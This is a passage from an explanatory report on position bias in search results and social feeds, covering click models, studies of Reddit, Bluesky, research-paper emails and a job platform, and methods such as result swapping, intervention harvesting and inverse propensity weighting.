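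Suppose users examine the item at rank 1 every time and the item at rank 5 a fifth of the time, and click whatever they judge relevant. They always recognise a relevant item, but they mistake 20% of irrelevant items for relevant ones at rank 1 and 5% at rank 5. Click rate then rises with relevance with a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of 0.2 at rank 1, and a slope of 0.19 and an intercept of 0.01 at rank 5. An item with a relevance of 0.10 gets a click rate of 28% at rank 1, while a more relevant item, at 0.20, gets 4.8% at rank 5.

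The usual correction for position bias divides each click rate by the chance of examination. That still puts the weaker item ahead, at 28% to the better item's 24%. Subtracting the intercept and then dividing by the slope recovers 0.10 and 0.20 exactly. Vardasbi and colleagues proved that no method that only reweights clicks can correct for trust bias in general. Reweighting can make up for clicks lost to position bias, but trust bias adds clicks that an item did not earn, and those need to be subtracted.

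According to *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025), setting every intercept in the formula to zero gives the position-based model, and setting both the slope and the intercept to zero below some rank describes a page that shows no items past that rank. The formula does not cover the cascade model, because the formula's slopes and intercepts depend only on rank.

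This kind of trust may be weaker in feeds. People use a search engine because they expect it to put the best answer first, but they may not expect a feed to put the best post first. Other signals, such as visible like counts, may have a similar influence in feeds.

### How neighbouring items change a click

The students who got reversed results looked further down the page, and the average rank of the results they clicked went from 2.66 to 4.03. They also clicked less, 0.64 times per search instead of 0.80, and clicked on worse results. Joachims and colleagues called this quality bias. A click on a page of poor results is weaker evidence that the item is good than a click on a page of strong ones.

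They suggested reading clicks as comparisons instead. If a user skips the second result and clicks the third, the user probably prefers the third. Preferences inferred this way matched the judges' preferences about 81% of the time in the first phase, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. This method also avoids most of the trust problem, because it only counts cases where the user passed over a higher result.

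Neighbours can also draw attention to an item. For example, a product stands out if it is the only one on a shop's results page with a "Best Seller" tag. *On the Impact of Outlier Bias on User Clicks* (2023) reports a user study that compared click rates for the same items when they stood out from the list and when they did not. Users were more likely to click the items that stood out, and also the items next to them, so the paper's click model accounts for the unusual item's position. A strong neighbour can reduce an item's clicks by ending the search, as the UK MySpace site did, or increase them by catching the user's eye.

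### Why search models fit feeds badly

The cascade model assumes that a click ends the session, but people rarely leave a feed after liking a post, as Jeunen points out. A session can therefore contain several likes or none.

Suppose a user likes 5% of the posts they examine and goes on to the next post 90% of the time, whether or not they liked the last one. Then about 66% of sessions contain no likes, 24% contain one and 11% contain two or more. The cascade model rules out sessions with two or more likes because it assumes that users stop at their first like. It also wrongly implies that users in the sessions with no likes rejected every item on the list, which is impossible in the many feeds that have no end.

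The dynamic Bayesian model can represent these sessions if every *s<sub>i</sub>* is set to zero, so that a like never makes the user stop. The chance of examination then becomes *γ<sup>r−1</sup>*, the geometric curve, and the model reduces to a position-based one in which the posts above make no difference. Treating posts separately is a weakness in search but suits likes fairly well.

Satisfaction is still hard to measure in feeds. Search results link to content elsewhere, while a feed mostly shows the content itself, so a user can watch a video, enjoy it and scroll on, leaving no record except viewing time. In the dynamic Bayesian model, that user counts as unsatisfied. People also differ a lot in how often they record their enjoyment. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance of a like and the viewer's past rate of liking posts, but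 only 0.15 for follows. A like from someone who likes almost everything is weaker evidence about a post than a like from someone who rarely likes anything.

What users see affects how long they stay, so the stopping rule should not be dropped completely. *Intra-session Context-aware Feed Recommendation in Live Systems* (2022) treats a session as a chain of decisions to scroll or click, each depending on the user's experience of the session so far.

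The right model also depends on the action. Most sessions in the main feed that Jeunen studied end with a tap into a second feed, so a cascade model may describe taps better than likes.

### Choosing a film from a carousel

Carousels are closer to search, because people usually settle on one film. The older carousel model assumes that users read the row titles from the top until one appeals to them, then work through that row from left to right. de Leon-Martinez and colleagues compared this cascade model with position-based models on 2,387 clicks from the *RecGaze* eye-tracking study. On click prediction, where scores closer to zero are better, the cascade model scored −0.235, most position-based models about −0.230, and their model that also used eye tracking −0.226. The differences are small, although a crude model that gave every film a 1% chance of a click scored −0.323.

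Position-based versions with the same click score, −0.2304, differed considerably in how well they predicted where people had looked. Their combined scores for clicks and examination ranged from −0.744 to −1.015, compared with −0.969 for the crude model.

The recordings also contradict the assumption that an item is equally relevant at every rank. Kang looked only at films that viewers had examined and found that the chance of a click still varied by row, even though the experimenters had shuffled the rows. Viewers may trust the ranking, or they may compare the films they have seen, so that the same film does better among weaker ones.

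The model that Kang is developing builds in this comparison, because the user picks one film from the set that scrolling and swiping have brought into view. If film *i* has appeal *u<sub>i</sub>* and the possible sets are *C<sub>k</sub>*, then

$$P(\text{click on } i) = \sum_{k:\, i \in C_k} P(C_k)\, \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{j \in C_k} e^{u_j}}$$

If two equally appealing films are in the set, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. Adding a third film with the same appeal cuts this to 33%, even if the user has examined all three. In the position-based model, the third film would not affect the other two films' chances. This competition is probably weaker for likes, since liking one post doesn't prevent a user from liking the next.

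### How certain the estimates are

The carousel scores show a general problem with models that multiply two unknown quantities. A click rate of 9% could come from a post that 90% of users examine and 10% of those users like, or from one that 30% examine and 30% of those users like. The second post is three times as relevant. Data on the same post at several ranks helps to tell these cases apart, but many posts have few views.

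Most methods return a single best estimate for the relevance of each item and for the chance that a user examines each rank. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis instead trained a model to estimate a beta distribution for each, which gives a range of plausible values. For relevance, a neural network produces the distribution from the item's features, so the model can handle items that nobody has seen yet.

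They tested it on simulated clicks, so they knew the true values. The simulated users examined each of five ranks *r* with probability 1/*r*. The new model predicted clicks better than the usual version, which gives single estimates, and for each rank it placed most of its probability near the true value. The single estimates were consistently too low for the first three ranks, and an estimate of exposure based on them would include that error.

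The simulated users followed the position-based model exactly, so the experiment cannot show how well the method works when clicks are affected by users' trust in the ranking, by neighbouring items or by sessions that end after a click. There is also no objective way to check whether the ranges have the right width. In theory, the training method gets its best result by shrinking each range to a single point, so Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis treat the ranges as a useful approximation of uncertainty.

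## How large the position effect is in practice

The simplest way to measure the effect of rank is to show people the same posts in different orders. Outside researchers can rarely do this on a live feed, because the company decides the order. Most have worked with screenshots, public snapshots of a trending page, or feeds they run themselves. Their estimates vary widely. One is that a post loses about a third of its engagement in the lower half of a ten-post list, and another is that it loses three quarters by rank 5.

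### The same ten posts in ten orders

Reddit is a discussion site made up of communities called subreddits. Its r/popular feed gathers the most active posts from nearly all subreddits and shows them to every visitor in the same order. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) used r/popular for a randomised experiment with 585 US adults who had used Reddit before.

Participants looked at three screenshots of the feed, each with ten posts. They had two minutes per screenshot to pick one to three posts they would like to read more about. The researchers made ten versions of each screenshot. From one version to the next, the last post moved to the top and the others moved down one rank. Each post therefore appeared at every rank with almost the same neighbours, which can also affect how often people click it.

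The participants made 4,733 selections from 1,755 screenshots.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selections | 628 | 510 | 506 | 545 | 488 | 456 | 391 | 397 | 386 | 426 |
| Share of screenshots | 36% | 29% | 29% | 31% | 28% | 26% | 22% | 23% | 22% | 24% |

Chan and colleagues estimated the effect with a model that allowed for differences between posts and for participants' age, gender, education and interests. The odds of selection were about 40% lower at ranks 6 to 10 than at rank 1. These odds (the chance that a post is selected divided by the chance that it isn't) fall faster than the chance itself. In the raw counts, the chance of selection fell by about a third, from 36% at rank 1 to an average of 23% at ranks 6 to 10.

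The estimates for ranks 2 to 5 are less certain. In one version of the experiment, the odds at rank 4 were 7% lower than at rank 1, with a plausible range from 23% lower to 14% higher. Rank 10 did slightly better than ranks 7 to 9, which may be due to chance or because the last post in a list stands out.

The limit of three selections, which feeds don't place on likes, probably explains part of the drop. Participants picked 2.7 posts per screenshot on average, so they must have used all three choices at least about 70% of the time. Someone who starts at the top and has made three choices by rank 6 has little reason to read on.

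Participants also rated some posts on personal relevance, quality and whether they seemed exaggerated or misleading. Rank made no significant difference to any of these ratings. If people had trusted the order, as the students who used Google seemed to, they should have rated the same post more highly at the top. But the rating form opened in a pop-up that hid the rest of the feed, so participants may have lost track of where the post had been. The ratings are therefore only weak evidence that trust does not contribute to the position effect.

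### Why people said they chose a post

At the end, Chan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided which posts to select, letting them tick several reasons. Only 27 of the 585 (4.6%) ticked the post's position. The most common reasons were the post's content (94%) and the subreddit (30%).

Position affected participants' choices much more than their answers suggested, since hardly anyone mentioned it. The odds of selecting a post were 40% lower in the lower half than at the top, or equivalently 67% higher at the top. By comparison, the odds were 40% higher when a participant had said they were interested in the post's topic, and 110% higher when the post came from a subreddit they had listed as one they visit often. Position therefore had more influence than interest in the topic.

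The participants may still have answered honestly. People can compare posts entirely on content while rank affects which posts they look at carefully, and it is hard for them to notice a post they have skimmed past. If so, asking users why they liked something will not reveal position bias.

The experiment also tested whether people follow the crowd by showing two groups the same posts, one with upvote and comment counts and one without. Neither the presence of the counts nor their size significantly affected selection. Each additional 1,000 upvotes was associated with 0.3% higher odds of selection, with a plausible range from 0.6% lower to 1.2% higher. The counts did not change the effect of rank either. In a straight-line fit, the odds fell by 6.6% per rank in both groups.

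This result probably doesn't extend to ordinary feeds. Most of the posts had tens of thousands of upvotes because r/popular had already selected them for popularity, so participants could learn little from the upvote counts about how the posts differed. An ordinary feed can put a post with three likes next to one with thirty thousand. The estimated effect of showing the counts at all was also very imprecise, ranging from 23% lower odds to 63% higher.

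### What a ten-post screenshot leaves out

In a live feed, low-ranked posts lose engagement mainly because people stop scrolling before they reach them. The experiment removed most of this loss because the researchers paid participants to complete a task, the list ended after ten posts, and anyone who left for another app partway through would not finish. Participants spent a median of 55 seconds on the ten posts. The remaining effect is mostly that of rank on people who are willing to go through the whole list.

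As a rough calculation, suppose scroll depth in a feed follows the Yule-Simon curve with *ρ* = 0.5. On average, about 32% of users would reach a post at ranks 6 to 10. If those users picked the post 65% as often as they would at rank 1, as the participants in the screenshot experiment did, it would get 0.32 × 0.65 = 21% of the engagement it would get at rank 1. The experiment alone gives 65% because it measures only the second factor. The 21% estimate is somewhat too low if some participants also stopped before the end of the list, because the calculation then counts their stopping twice.

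Chan and colleagues expected stronger effects in longer feeds, for example between rank 1 and rank 50. They also listed limits of the material, which showed each video as a single still frame and only the first picture of each image gallery. The 50 posts came from five moments in July 2025, and 17 were about politics, which several participants said they were tired of. Still, 81% of participants thought they were likely to encounter similar content in their normal use.

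### Comments on the live r/popular feed

Some of the same researchers also studied the live feed, whose order they could not change. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues recorded the top 100 posts on r/popular every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023. They randomly sampled 10,000 posts, which together appeared in about 1.5 million snapshots, and counted the comments each post gained between one snapshot and the next.

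At rank 1, a post with typical features gained about two new comments every two minutes, not counting toxic comments and those that moderators had removed. The number fell fairly steadily from rank 2 to rank 80 and then dropped sharply. None of the smooth position curves predicts a sudden drop at one rank. The drop could come from the way Reddit loads the feed, or from the mix of posts at the bottom, where posts enter and leave the top 100.

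A curve like this cannot show how much of the difference rank causes. Reddit ranks r/popular partly by recent activity, so comments also raise a post's rank. To get closer to a causal estimate, the researchers used each post's age, title, current rank and comment history to estimate how likely it was to climb the feed at that moment. They then compared posts that climbed with posts that had similar chances but stayed in place or fell. Posts that had climbed at least one rank gained 8% more comments before the next snapshot than the comparison group, and posts that had climbed at least five ranks gained 10% more. Toxic and removed comments rose by similar percentages, so a higher rank seems to bring more comments of every kind.

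The comparison has a gap because the matching did not account for votes, and recent votes were the strongest predictor of a post moving up in the same data. A burst of votes could push a post up the feed and also reflect a wave of interest that would have brought comments anyway. If rank alone were responsible, one would also expect a climb of five or more ranks to help considerably more than a typical climb, but it helped only slightly more. The researchers say they cannot claim "true causality".

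Other features of the data would make the effect look too small. The count includes comments from people who found the post in its own subreddit or on their home page, where its rank on r/popular has no effect. The two-minute interval may also miss comments from people who see a post at its new rank and read it before commenting.

### A feed in order of time

Bluesky lets anyone build a feed that other users can add to their app. Greenwood and Garg (2026), in *Paper Skygest*, described one they have run since March 2025. It shows people posts about research papers from the accounts they follow, newest first, and has more than 1,000 users a day. Because the order depends only on time, the feed does not systematically place the best posts at the top, as a feed that ranks by predicted engagement would.

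Greenwood and Garg looked at 5,201 likes and 1,046 reposts that users made within 30 seconds of opening the feed. A post can appear at several ranks as newer posts push it down, so the researchers recorded the highest rank it had reached in each user's feed. Users were four times as likely to like a post that had appeared first as one that had never appeared higher than fifth. The drop was steeper for reposts.

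This is close to the 1/*r* curve, under which rank 1 gets five times the exposure of rank 5. The ratio is 2.6 under the logarithmic curve and 2.5 under the Yule-Simon curve with *ρ* = 0.5. But the ratio of likes equals the ratio of exposure only if posts at the two ranks are equally appealing to the people who see them, and Greenwood and Garg warn that they may not be. For example, someone might open the feed to like a friend's post about a new paper just after it goes up. The post is first because it is new, and it gets the like because the user came for it. Greenwood and Garg write that only a randomised trial of the order could deal with this problem.

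The way the researchers measured rank may add to the problem. People who check the feed many times a day see most posts while they are still near the top, and people who check once a week find most posts further down. The data for rank 1 therefore probably come disproportionately from frequent visitors, who may also be more inclined to like posts. The 30-second window also favours the top, since few people get through twenty posts in that time, although the same pattern appeared with longer windows.

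The records also didn't show where in the app a user had liked a post. If the same new post was at the top of another feed, a like from there could count towards Paper Skygest. Bluesky also sometimes loads a feed before the user has opened it, so some posts were recorded as shown when they weren't.

### Announcement emails and job listings

Position effects also appear in ordered lists outside social media. Greenwood and Garg cite two studies of emails that announce new research papers. One, by Feenberg and colleagues, examined the email in which the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US organisation, lists its members' new working papers. It found that the paper at the top got 33% more views and 27% more citations. The people who produce the email regard its order as random, which makes this one of the better natural experiments on rank.

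Haque and Ginsparg studied the daily emails from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before publication. In several fields of physics, the papers at the top had over 50% more citations and visibility. Papers at the very end of the list also did better than those in the middle. Scroll depth cannot explain this pattern, because the share of readers who reach a position never increases further down the list. However, readers can easily jump to the end of an email, and most feeds have no end to jump to.

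For a paper's position in the email to affect its citations, a researcher has to read the email, open the paper, remember it and cite it, perhaps a year later. The researcher can also come across the same paper by many other routes in the meantime. A 27% citation advantage under these conditions suggests that a brief difference in attention can have lasting effects, at least among researchers.

*Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) studies Timee, Japan's largest platform for one-off shifts. The app recommends 16 jobs to each worker, who can save a job as a favourite and be notified whenever the employer posts a new shift for it. Across about 814,000 recommendations, workers were about 10 percentage points less likely to save a job at rank 16 than at rank 1.

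The study's sample sizes imply that workers saved about 37% of the jobs they saw, so the 10-point gap is roughly a quarter of the average rate. Some of the gap must come from the jobs themselves, because Timee normally gives the top positions to jobs it expects a worker to save. Sekiya and colleagues ran a field experiment in January and February 2026, but it changed which jobs the app recommended and did not randomise their order. They therefore describe the gap as consistent with position bias, not as a causal effect.

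### Simulated users

Some researchers now test changes to feeds on language models that simulate users. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) created 13,835 such agents and gave each one 20 feeds of 40 Twitter posts. In one condition, two news posts replaced two others at random places in the feed. In another, two news posts went in the first and third places. The agents' likes, reposts, comments and follows on news rose from 0.23 per feed with random placement to 1.62 with placement near the top, about seven times as many.

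The 1/*r* curve predicts a ratio of about six for this comparison, so the simulated result looks plausible. But the agents did not scroll. Each one received all 40 posts in one block of text and chose all its actions at once, so it could not lose interest and leave. The effect must come from how the model weighs text that appears early in its input, which differs from how scrolling affects people. Li and colleagues checked the effect of adding news against an experiment with real people, but not the effect of moving it to the top. They present simulations as a way to choose which ideas to test on people.

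### Comparing the estimates

The table covers the studies of real people. The arXiv email lists papers in order of submission, which authors can influence by choosing when to submit.

| Study | Setting | Was rank randomised? | Outcome | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, experiment | Screenshots of ten posts from r/popular | Yes | Selecting a post to read | Odds about 40% lower at ranks 6–10 than at rank 1 |
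| Chan and colleagues, audit | Top 100 posts on the live r/popular feed | No, matched comparison | New comments within two minutes | 8% more after climbing at least one rank, 10% after at least five |
| Greenwood and Garg | Paper Skygest, newest posts first | No | Likes within 30 seconds | Rank 1 liked four times as often as rank 5 |
| Feenberg and colleagues | NBER email | Effectively, according to its producers | Views and citations | 33% more views and 27% more citations for the first paper |
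| Haque and Ginsparg | arXiv email | No | Citations and visibility | Over 50% more for papers at the top |
| Sekiya and colleagues | 16 recommended jobs on Timee | No | Saving a job as a favourite | About 10 percentage points lower at rank 16 than at rank 1 |

These figures use different scales, but some can be converted to ratios. In the Reddit experiment, participants selected the post at rank 1 about 1.3 times as often as the post at rank 5. On Paper Skygest, the same comparison gives a ratio of 4. The top NBER paper was also viewed about 1.3 times as often, but that compares it with the other papers in general, not with the one at rank 5.

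People leaving the feed early probably accounts for much of the gap. Paper Skygest's users could leave after one post, as many people who open an app do. The Reddit participants had to finish the task, and an email makes the whole list easy to look through.

Confounding probably explains some of the remaining variation in the ratios. The two settings with a random or nearly random order have the smallest ratios, as expected if differences between posts or users inflate the others. But few people in those two settings have a reason to stop early, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each factor contributes. On Timee, the order favours jobs that workers were likely to save anyway, which exaggerates the effect of rank. On Paper Skygest, visits from people who arrive for a new post may also exaggerate it.

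The size of the measured effect also depends on which action researchers count. The Reddit participants had to select at least one post in ten, so they had a reason to compare several. Paper Skygest's users liked fewer than 1% of the posts they were shown and could stop looking at any point. Comments and citations can also come from people who never saw the list, which dilutes the effect. List length matters too, because a study of ten posts cannot detect the drop that the r/popular audit found at rank 80. The audit's 8% is for a single step up the feed, so it is not comparable with the difference between the top and the bottom.

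For a feed that people can leave at any time, the Reddit experiment is therefore better read as a lower estimate of the effect of rank, and the fourfold ratio from Bluesky as a possible upper estimate for the first five posts. The effect will vary between feeds and users. None of the studies in the table used the main feeds of Facebook, X, TikTok or YouTube. Greenwood and Garg note that social media companies have generally not released records of which users saw and engaged with which posts. Even the randomised logs from ShareChat mainly showed how far people scroll, rather than how much more often they like the same post when it ranks higher.

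### A trial with parallel feeds

A randomised experiment listed in the American Economic Association's RCT Registry could narrow the range. It uses the Trending News feed on Bluesky, offered by Graze, a service for building custom feeds. The researchers planned to randomly assign about 9,000 users to nine groups and, from 23 June to 23 September 2026, change how the feed ranked news. The trial was due to end in March 2027.

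The nine groups use three ranking rules, with three groups per rule. Each group's activity affects only its own ranking, so a post that gets a few early likes can rise to the top in one group while it stays low in another with the same rule. Researchers can therefore observe the same post at different ranks at the same time.

The registration includes a plan to estimate how the chance of a like or other positive interaction depends on a post's rank, holding constant the post itself, its age and its current engagement counts. Comparing showings of the same post addresses several problems in the Paper Skygest data. Rank is still not fully random, because a post rises in a group partly when that group's users like it. With about 1,000 users per group, some groups may happen to contain more people interested in a particular story.

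The same analysis will estimate the effect of the engagement counts that users see on each post. These counts cover all of Bluesky and are the same for every group. They should vary more in a news feed than they did among the posts on r/popular, so the trial may detect an effect that the Reddit experiment was poorly suited to detect.

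## Estimating the position effect from platform logs

Platforms have far more data on position than outside researchers do, because their logs record which posts each user received, at which ranks, and which ones the user engaged with. But a ranking system that works places posts higher when users are more likely to engage with them. A post at rank 1 therefore gets more likes partly because of its rank and partly because users were more likely to engage with it anyway. This confounding makes the effect of position look larger than it is.

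### Raw like rates exaggerate the effect

Propensity is the estimated probability that a user examines a given rank, and relative propensity is that probability divided by the probability for rank 1. Suppose every user examines rank 1 and a quarter of them examine rank 5, so rank 5 has a relative propensity of 0.25. Suppose also that the system ranks more relevant posts higher, so users like 4% of the posts they examine at rank 1 and 2% of those they examine at rank 5. The logs will show like rates of 4% at rank 1 and 0.25 × 2% = 0.5% at rank 5. Comparing these rates directly would suggest that rank 5 gets an eighth of the attention that rank 1 gets, when it gets a quarter.

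In *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*, Wang, Golbandi and colleagues (2018) studied two Google services, email search and file search. In both, click rates fell more steeply with rank than the position curve the researchers estimated from a randomised experiment.

### Comparing a post with itself

Comparing the same post at different ranks avoids confounding. Suppose a post gets 120 likes in 10,000 showings at rank 1 and 30 likes in 10,000 showings at rank 5. The post is equally good in both places, so the drop in like rate from 1.2% to 0.3% comes from rank, and rank 5 has a propensity of 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25 relative to rank 1.

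We can use that number, 0.25, to correct the like rates of other posts. Post A has a like rate of 1.0% at rank 1, and post B has 0.4% at rank 5. Dividing B's rate by 0.25 gives 1.6%, the rate we would expect B to get at rank 1. B is the better post, although its raw like rate is less than half of A's.

The correction depends on the estimate of 0.25, which is based on only 30 likes at rank 5. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.37, so B's corrected rate could be from 1.1% to 2.4%, and the uncertainty in B's own 0.4% widens that range further. B's rate is probably still higher than A's, but perhaps only slightly.

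Dividing by the exaggerated figure of one eighth would have put B at 3.2%, twice the right answer. Clicks over expected clicks, a common industry measure, has the same problem. It divides an item's clicks by the number an average item would get at the same ranks. *Linear-PAL* (Pawar, 2026) uses it to rank tours and activities at Viator. Because the average item at rank 1 is better than the average item at rank 5, the measure compares high-ranked items with stronger competition and makes them look worse than they are.

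Comparing a post with itself at two ranks works only if it was shown to similar users at both. If the system put the post at rank 1 for people it predicted would like it and at rank 5 for everyone else, the comparison is again confounded by user interest. Methods that change the order, or use past changes to it, avoid this by relying on differences in rank that are unrelated to how much the user will like the post.

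### Shuffling the top results

The most direct method is to put the top *N* posts in random order for a small share of sessions and count the likes at each rank. Randomizing the order makes average relevance the same at every rank, so the number of likes at each rank is proportional to the position curve, and no model of relevance is needed.

Shuffling results gives users worse rankings during the experiment. Wang and colleagues measured this decline with mean reciprocal rank, counting the clicked result as the relevant one. They compared shuffling with a milder experiment that randomly swapped two neighbouring results.

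| Change to the order | Email search | File search |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the top 3 emails or top 5 files | −13.9% | −31.0% |
| Swap ranks 1 and 2 | −6.8% | −12.4% |
| Swap ranks 2 and 3 | −0.6% | +3.8% |
| Swap ranks 3 and 4 | +0.2% | +1.1% |
| Swap ranks 4 and 5 | +0.4% | +0.4% |

Only the changes in the first two rows were statistically significant. Nearly all the harm comes from moving the top result.

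Shuffling also gives estimates only for the ranks that the experiment covers. To estimate the effect at rank 50 of a feed, a platform would have to shuffle 50 posts. The worse ordering may bother users less in feeds than in search, because someone scrolling for entertainment isn't looking for one particular post. ShareChat accepted this drawback to collect its data on scroll depth.

### Swapping pairs of ranks

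Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, proposed swapping the result at rank 1 with the result at some other rank *k* in a random subset of searches. The experimenter then compares the click rate of the results that stayed at rank 1 with that of the results that moved to rank *k*. Their average relevance, written *ρ̄* below, is the same in both cases and cancels:

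$$\frac{P(\text{click at rank } k)}{P(\text{click at rank } 1)} = \frac{v(k)\,\bar\rho}{v(1)\,\bar\rho} = \frac{v(k)}{v(1)}$$

They tried this for seven days on a live search engine for scientific articles, moving the top result to a random rank between 1 and 21. The lowest estimated propensity was about 0.12. The estimates were noisy, so the researchers smoothed them by blending in the ordinary click rate at each rank, which brings back some of the confounding. Still, a ranker trained on clicks corrected with these propensities significantly outperformed the engine's hand-tuned ranker in a live comparison.

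Swapping neighbouring results, as Wang and colleagues did, disturbs users less. The relative propensity of a low rank is then a product of steps:

$$\frac{v(k)}{v(1)} = \frac{v(2)}{v(1)} \times \frac{v(3)}{v(2)} \times \dots \times \frac{v(k)}{v(k-1)}$$

If the four steps from rank 1 to rank 5 are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75, the relative propensity of rank 5 is about 0.25. But errors in the steps multiply. If each step is 5% too high, the estimate for rank 5 is 22% too high, and over the 50 or 100 ranks of a long feed the error could be very large. The swaps also need to run for longer, because most of them are at ranks that get few clicks.

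In both Google services, the curves from swapping and shuffling matched closely, which supports the position-based model for those services. If neighbouring results had strongly affected clicks, shuffling the whole list would probably have produced a different curve from swapping two results.

A swap measures how rank affects clicks, which equals the effect on examination only if users who examine an item are equally likely to click it at every rank. In the earlier example of trust bias, users examine rank 5 a fifth as often as rank 1, but they are also more likely to click an irrelevant result they examine at rank 1. Swapping an item between these ranks would give a click ratio of 0.10 if its relevance is 0.10 and 0.13 if its relevance is 0.20, both below the true examination ratio of 0.2. *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* therefore estimates examination and trust separately.

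### Harvesting accidental swaps

Companies often change their ranking systems and usually test each new version on a random group of users. If the old version puts a post at rank 2 and the new one puts it at rank 5, users are randomly assigned to one rank or the other. In *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018) treated such cases as swaps that the company had already made, and called the method intervention harvesting.

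The method needs logs from at least two ranking systems and a record of where each system would have put each post. For every pair of ranks, the analyst collects the posts that one system would put at the first rank and another at the second, then divides the clicks at each rank by the number of sessions the corresponding system handled. If the old system served 90,000 sessions and the new one 10,000, then 900 clicks at the old rank and 25 at the new one are rates of 1% and 0.25%, a ratio of 0.25. A statistical model then fits one curve to all pairs of ranks at once, which uses far more of the data than chaining together the ratios between neighbouring ranks. In simulations, chaining needed at least ten times as much data to be equally accurate.

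Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on arXiv's search engine, using three rankers of similar quality. Only 7% of papers had the same rank in all three. Half of about 53,000 searches went to a swap experiment and half to harvesting. The two methods produced similar curves, but the harvested one had a clearly narrower confidence interval. Google Drive was a harder test, because its two rankers gave identical top fives for 75% of searches. The curve harvested from about 878,000 searches was still close to the one from a swap experiment, while raw click rates were much further off.

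Harvesting fails when the ranking systems agree, because no post changes rank, and it gets worse when they disagree so much that posts fall outside the ranks under study. The choice of system must not depend on the user or the search, which random assignment guarantees. Comparing successive versions of a system is riskier, since the audience may have changed in between. The risk is greater in feeds than in search, because posts go out of date within days and last month's version ranked different ones.

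A later paper, *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018), extends the method to position curves that vary with context. This extension should suit feeds, because people differ widely in how far they scroll.

### Fitting examination and relevance together

Expectation-maximisation estimates the position effect from ordinary logs, without an experiment. It starts with a guess at the position curve and a guess at the relevance of each post, then improves the two guesses in turn.

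In the expectation step, the algorithm works out why each post without a like might not have got one. Under the position-based model, the probability that the user examined such a post is

$$P(\text{examined} \mid \text{no like}) = \frac{v(r)\,(1-\rho)}{1 - v(r)\,\rho}$$

If the current guesses are *v(r)* = 0.5 and *ρ* = 0.2, the probability that the user examined an unliked post is 0.4 / 0.9, or 44%. There is an 11% chance that the user would have liked the post but never examined it. In the maximisation step, the algorithm sets each rank's propensity to the average probability that users examined the posts shown there, counting every liked post as examined. It updates relevance in the same way and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

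The original version estimates relevance separately for every pair of search and result, so the same pair must appear many times and at several ranks. This rarely happens in email search, so Wang and colleagues replaced the separate estimates with a model that predicts relevance from an item's features. The algorithm converged in about ten rounds, and its curve was much closer to the one from swaps than the raw click rates were. On email search, a ranker trained with this curve improved mean reciprocal rank by 1.95%, nearly as much as the 2.14% from the swap experiment. On file search, it made no difference, and even the curve from the swap experiment gained only 0.15%.

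However, when Agarwal and colleagues applied the same algorithm to their Google Drive data, its curve was far from the one they got from swaps, probably because of the relevance model. If that model underestimates how relevant the top results are, the algorithm attributes their extra clicks to position and overestimates the propensity of the top ranks. The method therefore needs an accurate relevance model, which is what the propensity estimates are meant to help build.

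### Position as a training input

A platform that trains a model to predict likes can add each post's rank to the inputs, so that the model can attribute some of the likes on top posts to their rank. But the rank isn't known at serving time, because the model's predictions determine it. Companies used to substitute a default rank, such as rank 1 for every candidate.

*PAL* (2019), from researchers at Huawei, pointed out that different default ranks can lead to completely different recommendations when the effect of rank in the model depends on the post. For example, if the model predicts that long videos do well at the top of the feed and badly further down, a default of 1 would favour them and a default of 10 would not. *PAL* instead uses separate models for examination and relevance, multiplies their outputs in training and drops the examination model at serving. In a three-week live test,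 it beat the older approach by 3% to 35% on click and conversion rates.

In the same year, YouTube described a similar design for recommending videos, with a small "shallow tower" for position beside the main network. Designs like this are now called two-tower models, and Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, list Airbnb and the Russian search company Yandex among those that have used them for search. The usual version adds the two outputs:

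$$P(\text{click}) = \sigma(\theta_r + \gamma)$$

Here *θ<sub>r</sub>* is the score for rank *r*, *γ* is the relevance score, and *σ* is a function that turns any number into a probability. When the platform serves posts, it sorts them by *γ* alone. It doesn't need a default value for *θ*, because adding the same *θ* to every post would not change their order.

Separating the two parts matters. When Wang and colleagues instead added position as an ordinary input to a decision-tree model and removed its contribution afterwards, the model ranked email 4.4% worse and files 3.1% worse than one that ignored position. When rank and the other inputs are strongly correlated, a model can attribute clicks to either, and if it attributes them to rank, it learns too little about the posts.

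Pawar reports a recent example from Viator, where rank alone predicts clicks very well, scoring 0.807 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A combination of a neural network and decision trees scored 0.819 at predicting clicks but only 0.674 on a measure of relevance with the position effect removed. A much simpler model, with heavy penalties on its use of rank, scored 0.816 and 0.763, so it predicted past clicks almost as well and relevance better. Pawar's model still sets every item to rank 1 at serving, and it lets the effect of rank vary by item, so *PAL*'s objection to defaults applies to it too. The comparison used logged traffic rather than a live test.

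### Inverse propensity weighting

Once a platform has a position curve, it can correct every like in its logs at once. Inverse propensity weighting divides each like by the propensity of the rank where it occurred. If the platform shows a post *n* times, with showing *i* at rank *r<sub>i</sub>* and *c<sub>i</sub>* equal to 1 for a like and 0 otherwise, the estimate of relevance is

$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{c_i}{v(r_i)}$$

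In the position-based model, *c<sub>i</sub>* is 1 with probability *v(r<sub>i</sub>)ρ*. The average value of each term is therefore

$$E\left[\frac{c_i}{v(r_i)}\right] = \frac{v(r_i)\,\rho}{v(r_i)} = \rho$$

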